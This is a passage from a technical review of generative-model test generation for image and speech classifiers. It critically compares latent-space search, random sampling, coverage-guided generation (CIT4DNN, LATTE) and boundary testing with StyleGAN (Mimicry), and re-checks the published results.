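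$$h'_i = (1 - \kappa_i)\,h_i + \kappa_i\,n_i, \qquad 0 \le \kappa_i \le 1$$

where $h_i$ is the original vector for phoneme $i$, $n_i$ is the random one and $\kappa_i$ is the weight. This leaves 30 weights to search. Because the mixing is linear, intermediate weights pull the vectors toward their average, as in the midpoint calculation above.

The search scores each candidate on the share of the sentence's content words that remain in the transcription and on the similarity of the new audio to the original. It keeps each candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores. It stops after 10,000 queries to the recogniser, or earlier if at least half of the content words have changed and the audio is still close to the original.

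Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also ran the same search directly on the sound wave, mixing random noise into it. This tests latent search better than SINVAD's comparison because ten people rated the results, scoring ten sentences per method from 1 to 5 for sound quality and coherence of content. The comparison included PGD, an attack that uses the recogniser's gradients to change the sound wave.

| Method | Sound quality | Coherence | Average queries |
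|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| Latent search (GATAS) | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Same search on the sound wave | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
| PGD | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

The latent search clearly beat the same search on the sound wave, but the sound-wave search works by mixing in noise, so poor sound was almost guaranteed. PGD also changes the sound wave, and its coherence rating was slightly higher than that of GATAS. Changing the sound wave therefore need not ruin the speech if the tester has access to gradients. The main advantage of GATAS is that it produces good audio without that access.

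The reported 98% success rate on the 100 test sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because any change in the transcription counts as a success. All the methods scored 98% or more.

The label is also in doubt, as it is with images. In one test, the recogniser transcribed "season for hikes" as "Caesar for Heiks". If the altered phonemes now sound like "Caesar" to people as well, the recogniser made no mistake. Participants rated how coherent the speech was but were not asked to write down what they heard, which would be an easy way to check the expected transcription. The study also used only one synthetic voice and one small recogniser, so it gives little idea of how larger systems would perform with real speakers.

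### Driving systems

Most work that uses generative models to test driving systems creates or modifies traffic scenarios rather than searching a latent space. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that researchers mainly use language models, vision-language models and diffusion models for this, and usually run the scenarios in a simulator. Common problems include poor output, weak results on situations that are rare in the training data, and heavy computing requirements.

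A simulator removes some of the difficulty with labels. If the car hits a pedestrian, the tester can record a collision without knowing which class the generator was supposed to produce. Someone still has to judge whether the scenario could happen on a real road and whether any driver could have avoided the collision.

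## Sampling and covering the latent space

A tester can draw latent vectors at random instead of searching for them, decode them and keep the images that the classifier gets wrong. A random image takes far less computer time to produce than one found by search, but it is also less likely to fool the classifier. Search is worth the extra computation only if failures are rare enough and the ones it finds hold up when people check them. Byun and colleagues compared the two methods using the same generator, and random sampling performed clearly better.

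### The two-stage conditional VAE

Random sampling needs a generator that turns most random vectors into realistic images. An ordinary VAE can fail to do this because of prior mismatch, the gap between the encoder's vectors and the Gaussian prior. Byun and colleagues dealt with this by using Dai and Wipf's two-stage VAE, to which they added class labels.

The first VAE learns to encode an image $x$ as a latent vector $z$ and decode it again. The latent vectors of all the training images then become the training data for a second VAE, which encodes each $z$ as another vector $u$. With $y$ as the class label, the second loss has the same form as the first:

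$$\text{loss}(z, y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{u \sim q'(u|z,y)}\big[\log p'(z|u,y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q'(u|z,y)\,\|\,p'(u)\big)$$

To make an image, the tester draws $u$ from a standard Gaussian and runs both decoders:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; z = D_2(u, y) \;\rightarrow\; x = D_1(z, y)$$

The second decoder is trained to reproduce the first encoder's vectors, so it turns a Gaussian vector into one like those the first decoder was trained on. The second latent space still matches the Gaussian only approximately, but Dai and Wipf proved that it fits better than the first.

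Both encoders and both decoders receive the class label during training. Generating tests requires only the decoders. For each test, the program picks a label at random, gives it to both decoders, and uses it as the expected label.

If the classifier's answer differs from the expected label, the program checks for duplicates. It compares $u$ with the vectors of earlier failures that have the same expected label, and discards the new one if any of them lies within a distance $k$. This assumes that distant vectors decode to different images, which may be false if some of the numbers in $u$ barely affect the image. Two random vectors of 32 numbers, the size used for MNIST, are also typically about 8 apart, so a small $k$ removes almost nothing from a random sample. The rule matters more for a search, where the candidates converge. (In the printed algorithm, the duplicate flag stays on after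 the first duplicate and blocks every later test. An implementation should reset it for each candidate.)

### The search objective

For the search, Byun and colleagues looked for images that made the classifier uncertain. They measured the uncertainty $\sigma(u)$ by running the classifier repeatedly on the decoded image with dropout switched on. The search then maximised

$$C(u) = w_1\,\frac{e^{\sigma(u)} - 1}{e^{\sigma(u)} + 1} + w_2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} e^{-u_i^2}$$

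where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights set by trial and error. The first term rises from 0 toward 1 as uncertainty grows. The second is a plausibility term, meant to keep the search where the training data are common.

The optimiser was particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a group of candidate vectors at random positions and gives each one a velocity. In every round, it adjusts each velocity toward the candidate's own best position so far and the whole group's best position so far.

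The plausibility term has two weaknesses, which some examples with 32 dimensions make clear.

| Latent vector | Plausibility term | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Every number at 0 | 32 | 0 |
| One number at 5, the rest at 0 | 31.0 | 5 |
| Every number at 0.18 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical random draw | About 18.5 | About 5.7 |

Moving a single number from 0 to 5 makes the vector about 270,000 times less probable under the Gaussian, but the term falls by only 3%, the same as for a small change of 0.18 in every number. The search can therefore increase uncertainty by pushing one number far outside the range seen in training.

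The term is also highest at the origin, but few latent vectors lie near it in a space with this many dimensions. A typical vector scores 18.5 out of 32, so the search can raise the plausibility score by moving away from typical vectors toward the origin. The paper gives the maximum as 1, which is correct only in one dimension.

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used a product instead of a sum when they built a monitor to flag unusual runway images for a taxiing aircraft:

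$$\text{conf}(z) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d} e^{-z_i^2/2}\Big)^{1/d} = e^{-\|z\|^2/(2d)}$$

With this score, moving one number to 5 lowers the result from 1 to 0.68, so the product largely fixes the first weakness. The score still peaks at the origin, however. A search would do better with a separate limit on each number and the penalty $(\|u\| - \sqrt{d})^2$, which is lowest at the typical length.

### Search compared with random sampling

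Byun and colleagues tested classifiers with accuracies of 99.15% on MNIST and 92.71% on Fashion MNIST, running each method until it had produced 1,000 inputs that the classifier misclassified. A person then checked each image and its expected label, and rejected images that were unrealistic or wrongly labelled. The remaining cases, which Byun and colleagues call valid, are the usable failures.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, sampling | Fashion MNIST, search | Fashion MNIST, sampling |
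|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Computer time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Misclassification-inducing inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Usable failures | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Usable failures per minute, including checking | 6.7 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 17.1 |

Checking took 1.7 seconds per image for MNIST, or about 28.3 minutes for 1,000 images. With checking included, the search took 46.2 minutes and gave 310 usable failures, or 6.7 a minute. Sampling took 34 minutes and gave 663, or 19.5 a minute.

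The search needed about 90 times fewer images on MNIST, but each one took 320 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 for a random image, mainly because the uncertainty measure is slow to compute. More of its images also failed the human check. Byun and colleagues think that favouring uncertainty made the images less realistic. This is plausible, since a classifier is often most uncertain about images that people also find unclear, but the faults in the plausibility term may have contributed. FID did not reflect the difference. On MNIST it was 31.1 for the search's failures and 29.4 for the sampled ones, although twice as many of the sampled ones were usable.

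The same figures give a rough idea of when search would pay. If the classifier gets a share $p$ of random images wrong, sampling costs as much per usable failure as the search did when

$$\frac{0.00114/p + 1.7}{0.663} = \frac{1{,}070 + 1{,}700}{310} \approx 8.9 \text{ seconds}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.027\%$, or one image in 3,700. The actual share was 0.33%, so failures would have to be about twelve times rarer. This assumes that the search would be just as fast against a better classifier, which is generous to it. The timings also need caution. A random Fashion MNIST image took 34 milliseconds, 30 times as long as an MNIST one, although the two generators were the same size, and the paper does not explain why.

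The experiment is a good reason to try sampling first, but it covers only one search method. A search guided by the margin between two classes needs one run of the classifier per image instead of many, so the point at which it starts to outperform sampling could be quite different.

Unlike a search, sampling also gives a failure rate. On MNIST, 663 of 300,256 generated images were usable failures, a rate of 0.22% with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. But this rate applies to generated images with every class equally common, and these seem to be easier to classify than real ones. The classifier disagreed with the expected label on 0.33% of the generated images but misclassified 0.85% of the real validation images. The error rate in use is therefore likely to be higher than the sampled rate.

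Neither method worked on the other two datasets that Byun and colleagues tried, CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet (a set of runway images used to tell how far an aircraft is from the centre line). The FID of random samples was 91.49 for CIFAR-10 and 157.65 for TaxiNet, compared with 8.80 for MNIST and 23.86 for Fashion MNIST. Many reconstructed CIFAR-10 objects were too blurred to recognise. Byun and colleagues reported no test results for either dataset, and a tester with a similarly poor generator should improve it before comparing ways of using it.

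### Dividing the latent space into cells

Random sampling produces common kinds of image again and again. A kind that makes up one image in 100,000 takes 100,000 draws on average to appear once. Even after a long run, the tester does not know which kinds are still missing.

Byun and Rayadurgam proposed a way of measuring this, called manifold combination coverage. They divide each latent dimension into $k$ sections of equal probability, which divides the whole space into $k^d$ cells. With three sections, for example, the cuts fall at −0.43 and 0.43. The encoder maps each test image to a cell, and

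$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cells that contain at least one test image}}{k^d}$$

If one latent dimension represented slant and another stroke width, full coverage would require thin, medium and thick strokes at each of three slants. The dimensions may not match features that people can name.

The trial used a VAE with eight latent dimensions, trained on MNIST. Each dimension was divided into three sections, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cells. The trial measured how well digits from EMNIST, a larger handwriting collection with 28,000 images of each digit, covered the latent space. For comparison, it also measured neuron coverage, the share of the classifier's neurons that a test set activates.

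| Test set | Latent cells covered | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the digit 1 | 14.1% | 73.3% |
| Only the digit 4 | 29.9% | 73.4% |
| All ten digits | 83.6% | 73.5% |

Latent coverage easily distinguishes a test set of only 1s from one with all ten digits, whereas neuron coverage barely does. Byun and Rayadurgam also measured how strongly the covered items were associated with the class label, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.83 for latent cells and 0.13 for neurons. This is good evidence that the cells reflect something visible in the images, though class is the easiest feature to capture because a VAE places images of the same digit together.

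The coverage figures for the individual digits add up to 214.6%, while all ten digits together cover 83.6% of the cells, so a covered cell holds images of about 2.6 different digits on average. If a cell holds both 4s and 9s, a test set could cover it with a 4 and never include a 9 from it. Coverage is therefore more informative when testers calculate it separately for each class.

The 60,000 MNIST training images leave about 735 cells (11.2%) empty. If the images followed the Gaussian prior exactly, each cell would contain about nine of them and probably none would be empty. One reason for the difference is that Byun and Rayadurgam used only the mean of each image's latent distribution, and the means vary less than the prior. Some combinations of features may also never occur in handwriting. Either way, 100% coverage is not a sensible target for real images. A generator can still produce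 an image for each empty cell, but the tester then has no real images from that cell to compare it with.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, later placed the cuts so that each section of a dimension contains the same number of training images, without relying on the Gaussian. They compared this coverage with several neuron-based measures, using nine models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and simulated driving. Latent coverage was better for assembling a test set with a balanced mix of inputs and only slightly worse at revealing failures. The results depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the settings, so a coverage target that works for one classifier may not suit another.

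### Covering combinations of a few dimensions

The number of cells grows too fast for most generators. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) note in *Input Distribution Coverage* that several of their datasets would need about $10^{81}$ cells. They also object that some latent dimensions carry only noise, so filling their sections adds nothing to the variety of the images, and that some cells lie where almost no data occur. They add that an encoder gives a latent vector to any image, even one that does not belong to the task, so irrelevant images can raise the coverage.

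Their own measure leaves out the noise dimensions and filters out images that a separate detector flags as unlike the training data. It requires every combination of sections within each set of $t$ dimensions, rather than across all dimensions at once. This is an established software testing technique called $t$-way coverage, based on the idea that most faults depend on a few factors at a time.

The saving is large. With nine latent dimensions and 20 sections each, there are $20^9$, or about 512 billion, full combinations. For $t = 3$, the number of combinations to cover is

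$$\binom{9}{3} \times 20^3 = 84 \times 8{,}000 = 672{,}000$$

and one test covers 84 of them, one for each choice of three dimensions. At least 8,000 tests are necessary, and in practice about 14,700 are enough.

### How CIT4DNN makes its tests

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turned this measure into a test generator. The tester chooses how common or rare the latent vectors should be, and the tool converts this into a range of vector lengths. It then computes a covering array, a list of tests that together include every required combination that can occur within that range.

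In a two-dimensional example adapted from theirs, each dimension has four sections of equal probability: A from −3.25 to −0.67, B from −0.67 to 0, C from 0 to 0.67, and D from 0.67 to 3.25. The tester wants rare vectors, with lengths between 2.90 and 3.25, which form a thin ring near the edge. For $t = 1$, every section must appear at least once in each dimension.

| Section in dimension 1 | Section in dimension 2 | A vector in the ring | Length |
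|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (−3.0, −0.2) | 3.01 |
| B | D | (−0.3, 3.0) | 3.01 |
| C | A | (0.4, −2.9) | 2.93 |
| D | C | (3.1, 0.5) | 3.14 |

A row such as (B, C) is impossible because both numbers are too small for the vector to reach the ring. Dola and colleagues list six rows and say that six are required, but these four are enough. For $t = 2$, the list would have 12 rows, one for each of the 16 squares except the four in the middle.

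For each row, the tool draws a random vector from that row's sections. If the vector falls outside the ring, a constraint solver finds another in the same sections that lies within the ring. For (B, D), the first draw might be (−0.3, 1.2), whose length of 1.24 is too short, and the solver might replace it with (−0.2, 3.0). The decoder then turns each vector into an image.

Swapping the columns gives new tests with little extra work. The row (B, D) becomes (D, B), which usually leads to a quite different image. The list depends only on the number of dimensions and the chosen settings, so the tester can reuse it with another generator that has the same number of latent dimensions.

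### Are rare latent vectors rare images?

CIT4DNN treats a vector as rare if it is unusually short or unusually long. In the MNIST generator, which has nine useful dimensions, the typical length is about 3. The rarest region that Dola and colleagues tested contains vectors with lengths of about 0.4 to 0.8 or about 6 to 6.8. Only about 0.01% of random vectors fall there, so the decoder has had almost no training on such vectors. If the training images followed the prior, about six of the 60,000 would have been in this region.

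Dola and colleagues counted a failure whenever two classifiers gave different answers. On real images, this can happen only when at least one classifier is wrong. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 got 0.95% and 1.47% of the MNIST test images wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2.42% of them. The table compares this limit with the results for the rarest region and for the normal region, which contains 99% of random vectors.

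| Dataset | Highest possible disagreement on real test images | Disagreement, normal region | Disagreement, rarest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

The failure rate rose in the rarest region for all three datasets. It also rose for TaxiNet, from 12.9% to 17.0%, but stayed at 6.0% for Udacity, a set of simulated driving scenes. Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become denser as inputs become rarer.

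The images may also become less clear. Even in the normal region, the classifiers disagreed on MNIST and SVHN at more than twice the highest rate possible on the real test images, which suggests that many of the generated images were odd or ambiguous. Dola and colleagues checked realism only in the normal region, using FID, similar measures and visual inspection. They expect images too far out to stop resembling the training data, but leave finding that point to later work. Until someone labels a sample from the rarest region, the rise from 5.2% to 19.6% is weak evidence about how a classifier handles rare but real digits.

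### What systematic coverage adds

CIT4DNN needs far fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same coverage. In the normal region for MNIST, it covered every combination of three dimensions with 14,600 tests in 15 seconds, while random sampling needed 100,000 tests and 137 seconds.

In the rarest region, CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour, kept the 158,000 that had the right length, and covered only 88% of the combinations. A tester can avoid discarding so many vectors by picking a random direction and then a length from the required range, because the direction of a Gaussian vector is independent of its length. Random sampling would still need more than 158,000 tests to cover every combination, so CIT4DNN uses at least 90% fewer tests.

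The comparison with SINVAD is less clear. In the normal region for MNIST, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671 in one pass. A version with twice as many tests found 1,339 in 50 seconds. In a rare region, CIT4DNN found over 50 times as many as SINVAD, but SINVAD does not try to reach such regions. The paper's introduction and results section give different ratios for these comparisons, so the raw counts are more reliable. Duan and colleagues object in the ARGUS paper that CIT4DNN may miss vulnerabilities because it looks for rare inputs rather than the classifier's weak points. Any method that ignores the classifier's output has this limitation, but ignoring the output also allows the same tests to be reused for every new version of the classifier.

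There is some evidence that covering latent combinations produces visible variety. Dola and colleagues compared their MNIST images with those from DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that deliberately varies features chosen by people, such as brightness and slant. A set of CIT4DNN tests from the normal and rarest regions covered more combinations of these features, although it took under two minutes to generate and DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour. Variety also increased as $t$ went from 1 to 3. However, malformed digits also vary in brightness and slant, so some of the extra variety may come from images that nobody would recognise.

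Tests with full coverage can also miss failures. The MNIST tests include every combination of three dimensions, but they reach at most 14,658 of the 512 billion full cells, about three in every 100 million. They can easily miss a failure that needs four particular features together. Each combination of three also appears in fewer than two tests on average, so if the classifier fails on 5% of the images with some combination, the tests will usually miss that failure.

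The cells describe only what the VAE has learned, so covering all of them will not reveal gaps such as a missing barred 7. A tester can encode held-out images to see which cells contain real images. There is usually enough data to do this when each cell combines only a few dimensions. With 10,000 images and 8,000 cells for each choice of three dimensions, about 70% of the cells should contain at least one image if the data match the prior. Failures in occupied cells deserve attention first. A failure in an empty cell may be a rare but genuine case or an image that could never occur, and only a person who knows the task can judge which.

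### Moving seeds toward other classes

LATTE, the VQ-VAE tool by Duan and colleagues, spreads its tests over directions instead of cells. It starts from real images that the classifier labels correctly and moves each one toward images of other classes, called anchors. To choose an anchor, it picks one of the other classes at random and then a random image from that class, so each class is chosen about equally often.

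With $z_s$ for the seed's latent vector and $z_a$ for the anchor's, LATTE divides the line between them into ten equal steps and moves $E$ steps along it:

$$z' = z_s + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_a - z_s)$$

The default is $E = 3$. The VQ-VAE then matches the result to its codebook and decodes it. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test, and the tool doesn't run the classifier while generating it. This makes generation fast. The tool took about nine seconds to generate 10,000 MNIST tests, compared with 38 seconds for Mimicry, which refines each image repeatedly.

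Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and CIT4DNN by making 10,000 images with each tool and counting how often two classifiers disagreed.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE's disagreements also involved more distinct pairs of classes, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of disagreements from each tool. This is partly because LATTE is designed to push each seed toward every other class.

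The large counts probably include many ambiguous images. The two SVHN classifiers both read more than 95% of real house numbers correctly, so they can disagree on at most 8.3% of the real test images, but they disagreed on half of LATTE's images. Duan and colleagues present the disagreements as signs of unstable decisions rather than proven errors, which is right, because nobody checked the images' labels.

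The paper is also inconsistent about the budget for the single-classifier results reported earlier, giving it as 10,000 tests per seed in some places and 10,000 in total in another. LATTE's 2,982 failures on MNIST are therefore either 0.3% or 30% of its tests. The 30% figure seems more likely because it is close to the 27.6% in the comparison with two classifiers.

Duan and colleagues chose $E = 3$ because the number of failures levelled off at three or four steps while the images kept moving away from their seeds. They measured this movement as the distance between image features from DINOv2, a general image-recognition network, with 0 meaning identical features. On MNIST, the distance averaged about 0.11 at three steps and reached about 0.29 at five. This distance cannot show where a label changes, because a small change to a digit can alter its class. Before using LATTE, a tester should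 have people label about 50 images at each step from one to five, and choose the largest step at which nearly all the images keep the seed's class.

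## Generating inputs at a chosen decision boundary

A search for any misclassification tends to return the confusions that are easiest to find. If a digit classifier often mistakes 4s for 9s, most of the tests will be 4s that look like 9s. A bank that uses the classifier to read cheques may care more about 1s and 7s. It can target that pair by generating boundary inputs, which are images for which the classifier gives two or more classes nearly equal probability.

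### Why choose the two classes

Boundary testing is an old technique for ordinary software. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2025) gives the example of a method that adds two integers. The tester tries five values for each integer: the smallest allowed value, the next one up, an ordinary value, the one just below the largest, and the largest. Testing every combination takes 25 tests. By contrast, a classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes, and nobody can write down where the boundary between any two classes lies.

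Finding a boundary input does not necessarily reveal a fault. If a 5 gradually turns into a 6, the classifier's answer has to change somewhere along the way, so the tester needs to know what people see at that point. If they still see a clear 5 when the two probabilities are equal, the classifier switches too early, and an image slightly further along is a usable failure. If people are unsure too, the classifier may be behaving sensibly. The next section discusses how to label such images.

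Most earlier tools do not target a particular second class. SINVAD in its basic form accepts any change of class near the seed. DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, looks for pairs of similar inputs that the classifier treats differently. Weißl and colleagues built Mimicry, which uses the StyleGAN generator to target a particular neighbouring class.

### How StyleGAN builds an image

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. An ordinary GAN feeds the latent vector $z$ into the generator's first layer. StyleGAN first uses a mapping network to turn $z$ into another vector $w$. Both vectors have 512 numbers.

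A second network, the synthesis network, generates the image. It always starts from the same learned 4-by-4 grid and doubles the resolution until the image reaches full size, with two layers at each resolution. The network therefore has 18 layers for images 1,024 pixels wide and eight for images 32 pixels wide.

Every layer receives $w$ and converts it into a style, which consists of a scale $y_s$ and a shift $y_b$ for each of the layer's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly some learned feature appears at each place in the image. The layer applies the style to feature map $x_i$ as follows:

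$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale and shift that the previous style applied, so each style directly controls only one layer. The tester can therefore use different vectors for different layers, and each will mainly affect features of a certain size.

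| Layers | Resolution | In faces | In bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 to 8 pixels | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses | Camera viewpoint |
| Middle | 16 to 32 pixels | Smaller facial features, open or closed eyes | Choice of furniture |
| Fine | 64 pixels and above | Colours and fine texture | Colours and details of materials |

Weißl and colleagues describe a different split for StyleGAN2, the later version that Mimicry uses for small images. The first three layers control shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

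The mapping network also helps separate visible features from one another. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. The vector $z$ has to follow a fixed distribution, so training bends the latent space until no region produces that combination. Hair length and sex then no longer correspond to separate straight directions. The vector $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending.

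Karras and colleagues used 40 facial attributes to measure how well a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. Their score is 1 for perfect separation and rises as separation gets worse. It was 10.78 for a traditional generator and 3.79 for StyleGAN.

The drawback is that some values of $w$ now represent combinations the generator never learned to generate. Karras and colleagues warn that such regions can lie even between two good images. They measured how quickly images change along straight lines in this space and got an average of 234.0 over whole lines but 195.9 at the ends, which fits the warning. This problem could affect Mimicry because all its tests lie between two generated images.

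### How Mimicry finds a boundary

Mimicry uses a conditional StyleGAN, whose mapping network turns $z$ and the class label into $w$. The synthesis network receives the label only through $w$, so blending the $w$ vectors of a 5 and a 6 also blends their classes. This makes the boundary easy to reach, but it removes a safeguard of ordinary conditional GANs, where the label given to the generator stays fixed throughout the search.

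In an example with the digit 5, the search runs like this:

1. The tester chooses 5 as the source class. Mimicry draws a random vector $w_0$ for that class and decodes it. If the classifier does not read the image as a 5, Mimicry draws again.
2. Mimicry looks up the classifier's second choice for the image, say 6, and draws a random vector $w_g$ for that class.
3. It makes a population of random weight lists, each with one weight between 0 and 1 for every layer.
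4. It uses each list to blend the two vectors, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it.
5. It scores each list on how evenly the classifier splits its probability between the two classes and on how much the list differs from earlier ones.
6. A genetic algorithm for several objectives, AGE-MOEA-2, produces new lists from the best ones, and the search returns to step 4.

With $\kappa_l$ as the weight for layer $l$, the blend is

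$$w'_l = \kappa_l\,w_0 + (1 - \kappa_l)\,w_g$$

The images that Mimicry rejects in step 1 are already misclassified. A tester should save them for labelling, because some may be usable failures and finding each one takes only one prediction.

The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its internals, and it needs no real images because it generates its own. To start from a particular real photograph, the tester would first have to invert the generator, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

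The target class can change during the search, because the score uses whichever class is currently the classifier's second choice. Weißl and colleagues argue that this helps the search escape dead ends and reach closer boundaries. But a search that starts out targeting the boundary between 5 and 6 may end at the boundary between 5 and 3. If the tester needs a particular pair of classes, the target vector and the score should both use the chosen class throughout.

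### Blending layers instead of swapping them

The original form of style mixing copies whole layers, such as the coarse layers from a car and the rest from a truck. This allows only weights of 0 and 1, so with eight layers, one pair of images gives 256 combinations, including the two originals. A single swap may move the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.10 and 0.85, skipping over the boundary. Intermediate weights let the search change a layer by a tenth and approach the boundary gradually.

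One advantage of swapping is that Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN for it. During training, they generated 90% of the images from two latent vectors, switching from one to the other at a random layer. This lowered the FID from 8.22 to 5.11 for images made from two vectors. The training did not directly include partial blends, so blending relies on the network also producing good images from intermediate vectors.

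### Measuring how close an image is to the boundary

Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the probabilities of the source and target classes. Mimicry's first objective, for a single target class, is the balance

$$\text{balance} = \frac{|P_s - P_t|}{P_s + P_t}$$

A lower value is better. (The paper's text describes the measure as rising when the probabilities become more equal, but under the formula it falls.) If the classifier gives 0.48 to the source, 0.44 to the target and 0.08 to a third class, the balance is 0.04/0.92, or 0.043.

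To evaluate the finished images, Weißl and colleagues use the boundary distance. This is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the classifier's probabilities and an ideal boundary, where the source and target have 0.5 each and every other class has 0. For the same image it is

$$\sqrt{(0.48-0.5)^2 + (0.44-0.5)^2 + 0.08^2} = \sqrt{0.0104} \approx 0.102$$

The two measures can disagree, as these invented cases show.

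| Source | Target | Other classes | Balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 for one class | 0.043 | 0.102 |
| 0.572 | 0.428 | None | 0.144 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 for each of eight classes | 0 | 0.632 |

In the bottom row, the balance is perfect even though the classifier is not confident in any digit, because dividing by $P_s + P_t$ penalises a low combined probability only when the two probabilities differ. The boundary distance identifies this case but cannot distinguish the first two rows. In one, some of the probability has gone to a third class, and in the other, the source has a higher probability than the target. A tester should therefore record both measures and discard images with a large boundary distance, however good their balance.

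Mimicry's second objective rewards novelty. It takes the smallest distance between a new weight list $p$ and an earlier one $a$, and divides it by the square root of the number of layers $L$:

$$\text{novelty score} = 1 - \min_{a,\,p} \frac{\|a - p\|}{\sqrt{L}}$$

The search also tries to lower this score. Two identical lists score 1, while a list of all 0s and a list of all 1s score 0. The formula compares weights, not images, so two lists with a low score may still produce nearly the same image.

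### How Mimicry compares with SINVAD and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues tested the three tools on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, mostly fish. The classifier was always a WideResNet-50-2, a standard image-recognition network. Each tool had to find ten boundary inputs per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions for each. DeepJanus edits a digit or garment as a vector drawing, so it could not handle CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

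The escape ratio is the share of finished images for which the source class is no longer among the classifier's top two. A lower ratio is better, because an escaped image no longer tests the source class's boundary. SINVAD's class escape rate is a different measure. Times are per 15,000 predictions.

| Dataset | Escape ratio, Mimicry | Escape ratio, SINVAD | Escape ratio, DeepJanus | Seconds, Mimicry | Seconds, SINVAD | Seconds, DeepJanus |
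|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 | 3 | 4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 | 3 | 8 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 | 4 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 81 | 5 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 413 | 8 | – |

Mimicry's boundary distance was significantly lower than the other tool's in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the comparison with SINVAD on MNIST (p = 0.283), where all three tools nearly always stayed at the right boundary. Weißl and colleagues also say that Mimicry covers a significantly wider range of target classes, but their tests support this in only three of the eight comparisons.

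SINVAD's search makes smaller and smaller mutations when the score stops improving, then ends. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it ended after the lowest possible number of predictions, so its escape ratio of 0.59 is weak evidence of how a VAE search with better settings would perform. The tools also used different generators, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of StyleGAN from the benefit of choosing a target class.

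Mimicry is much slower than SINVAD. At 79 seconds per image, it would take about ten hours to generate ten images for each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, while SINVAD would take 25 minutes. A tester who cares about only one pair could generate its ten images with Mimicry in 13 minutes.

### What people saw in the images

About 20 people per dataset judged ten images from each tool. They selected every class they could recognise in an image, or none. An image counted as valid for a participant who selected at least one class.

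| Dataset | Valid, Mimicry | Valid, SINVAD | Valid, DeepJanus | Source class seen, Mimicry | Source class seen, SINVAD | Source class seen, DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.790 | 0.830 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.690 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.944 | 0.757 | 0.816 | 0.417 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| SVHN | 0.865 | 0.673 | 0.790 | 0.240 | 0.134 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.589 | – | 0.470 | 0.255 | – |
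| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.707 | – | 0.188 | 0.243 | – |

Mimicry had the highest validity on every dataset, though its lead on ImageNet was negligible. It was less good at preserving the source class, which matters more than validity for producing usable failures. DeepJanus preserved the class more often on both digit datasets, probably because it makes small changes to an existing drawing.

When participants judged Mimicry's MNIST images, they chose the source class 46% of the time and the target class 42% of the time. The images are about as ambiguous to people as to the classifier, so they show where the decision boundary lies, but many of them are not evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

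On ImageNet, SINVAD's images kept their class slightly more often than Mimicry's. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs the picture, and a blurred fish in a 128-by-128-pixel image is still recognisable. Mimicry blends two animals into something that may not resemble either. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 0.055. With ten images per tool, a single image recognised by about half the participants would account for it.

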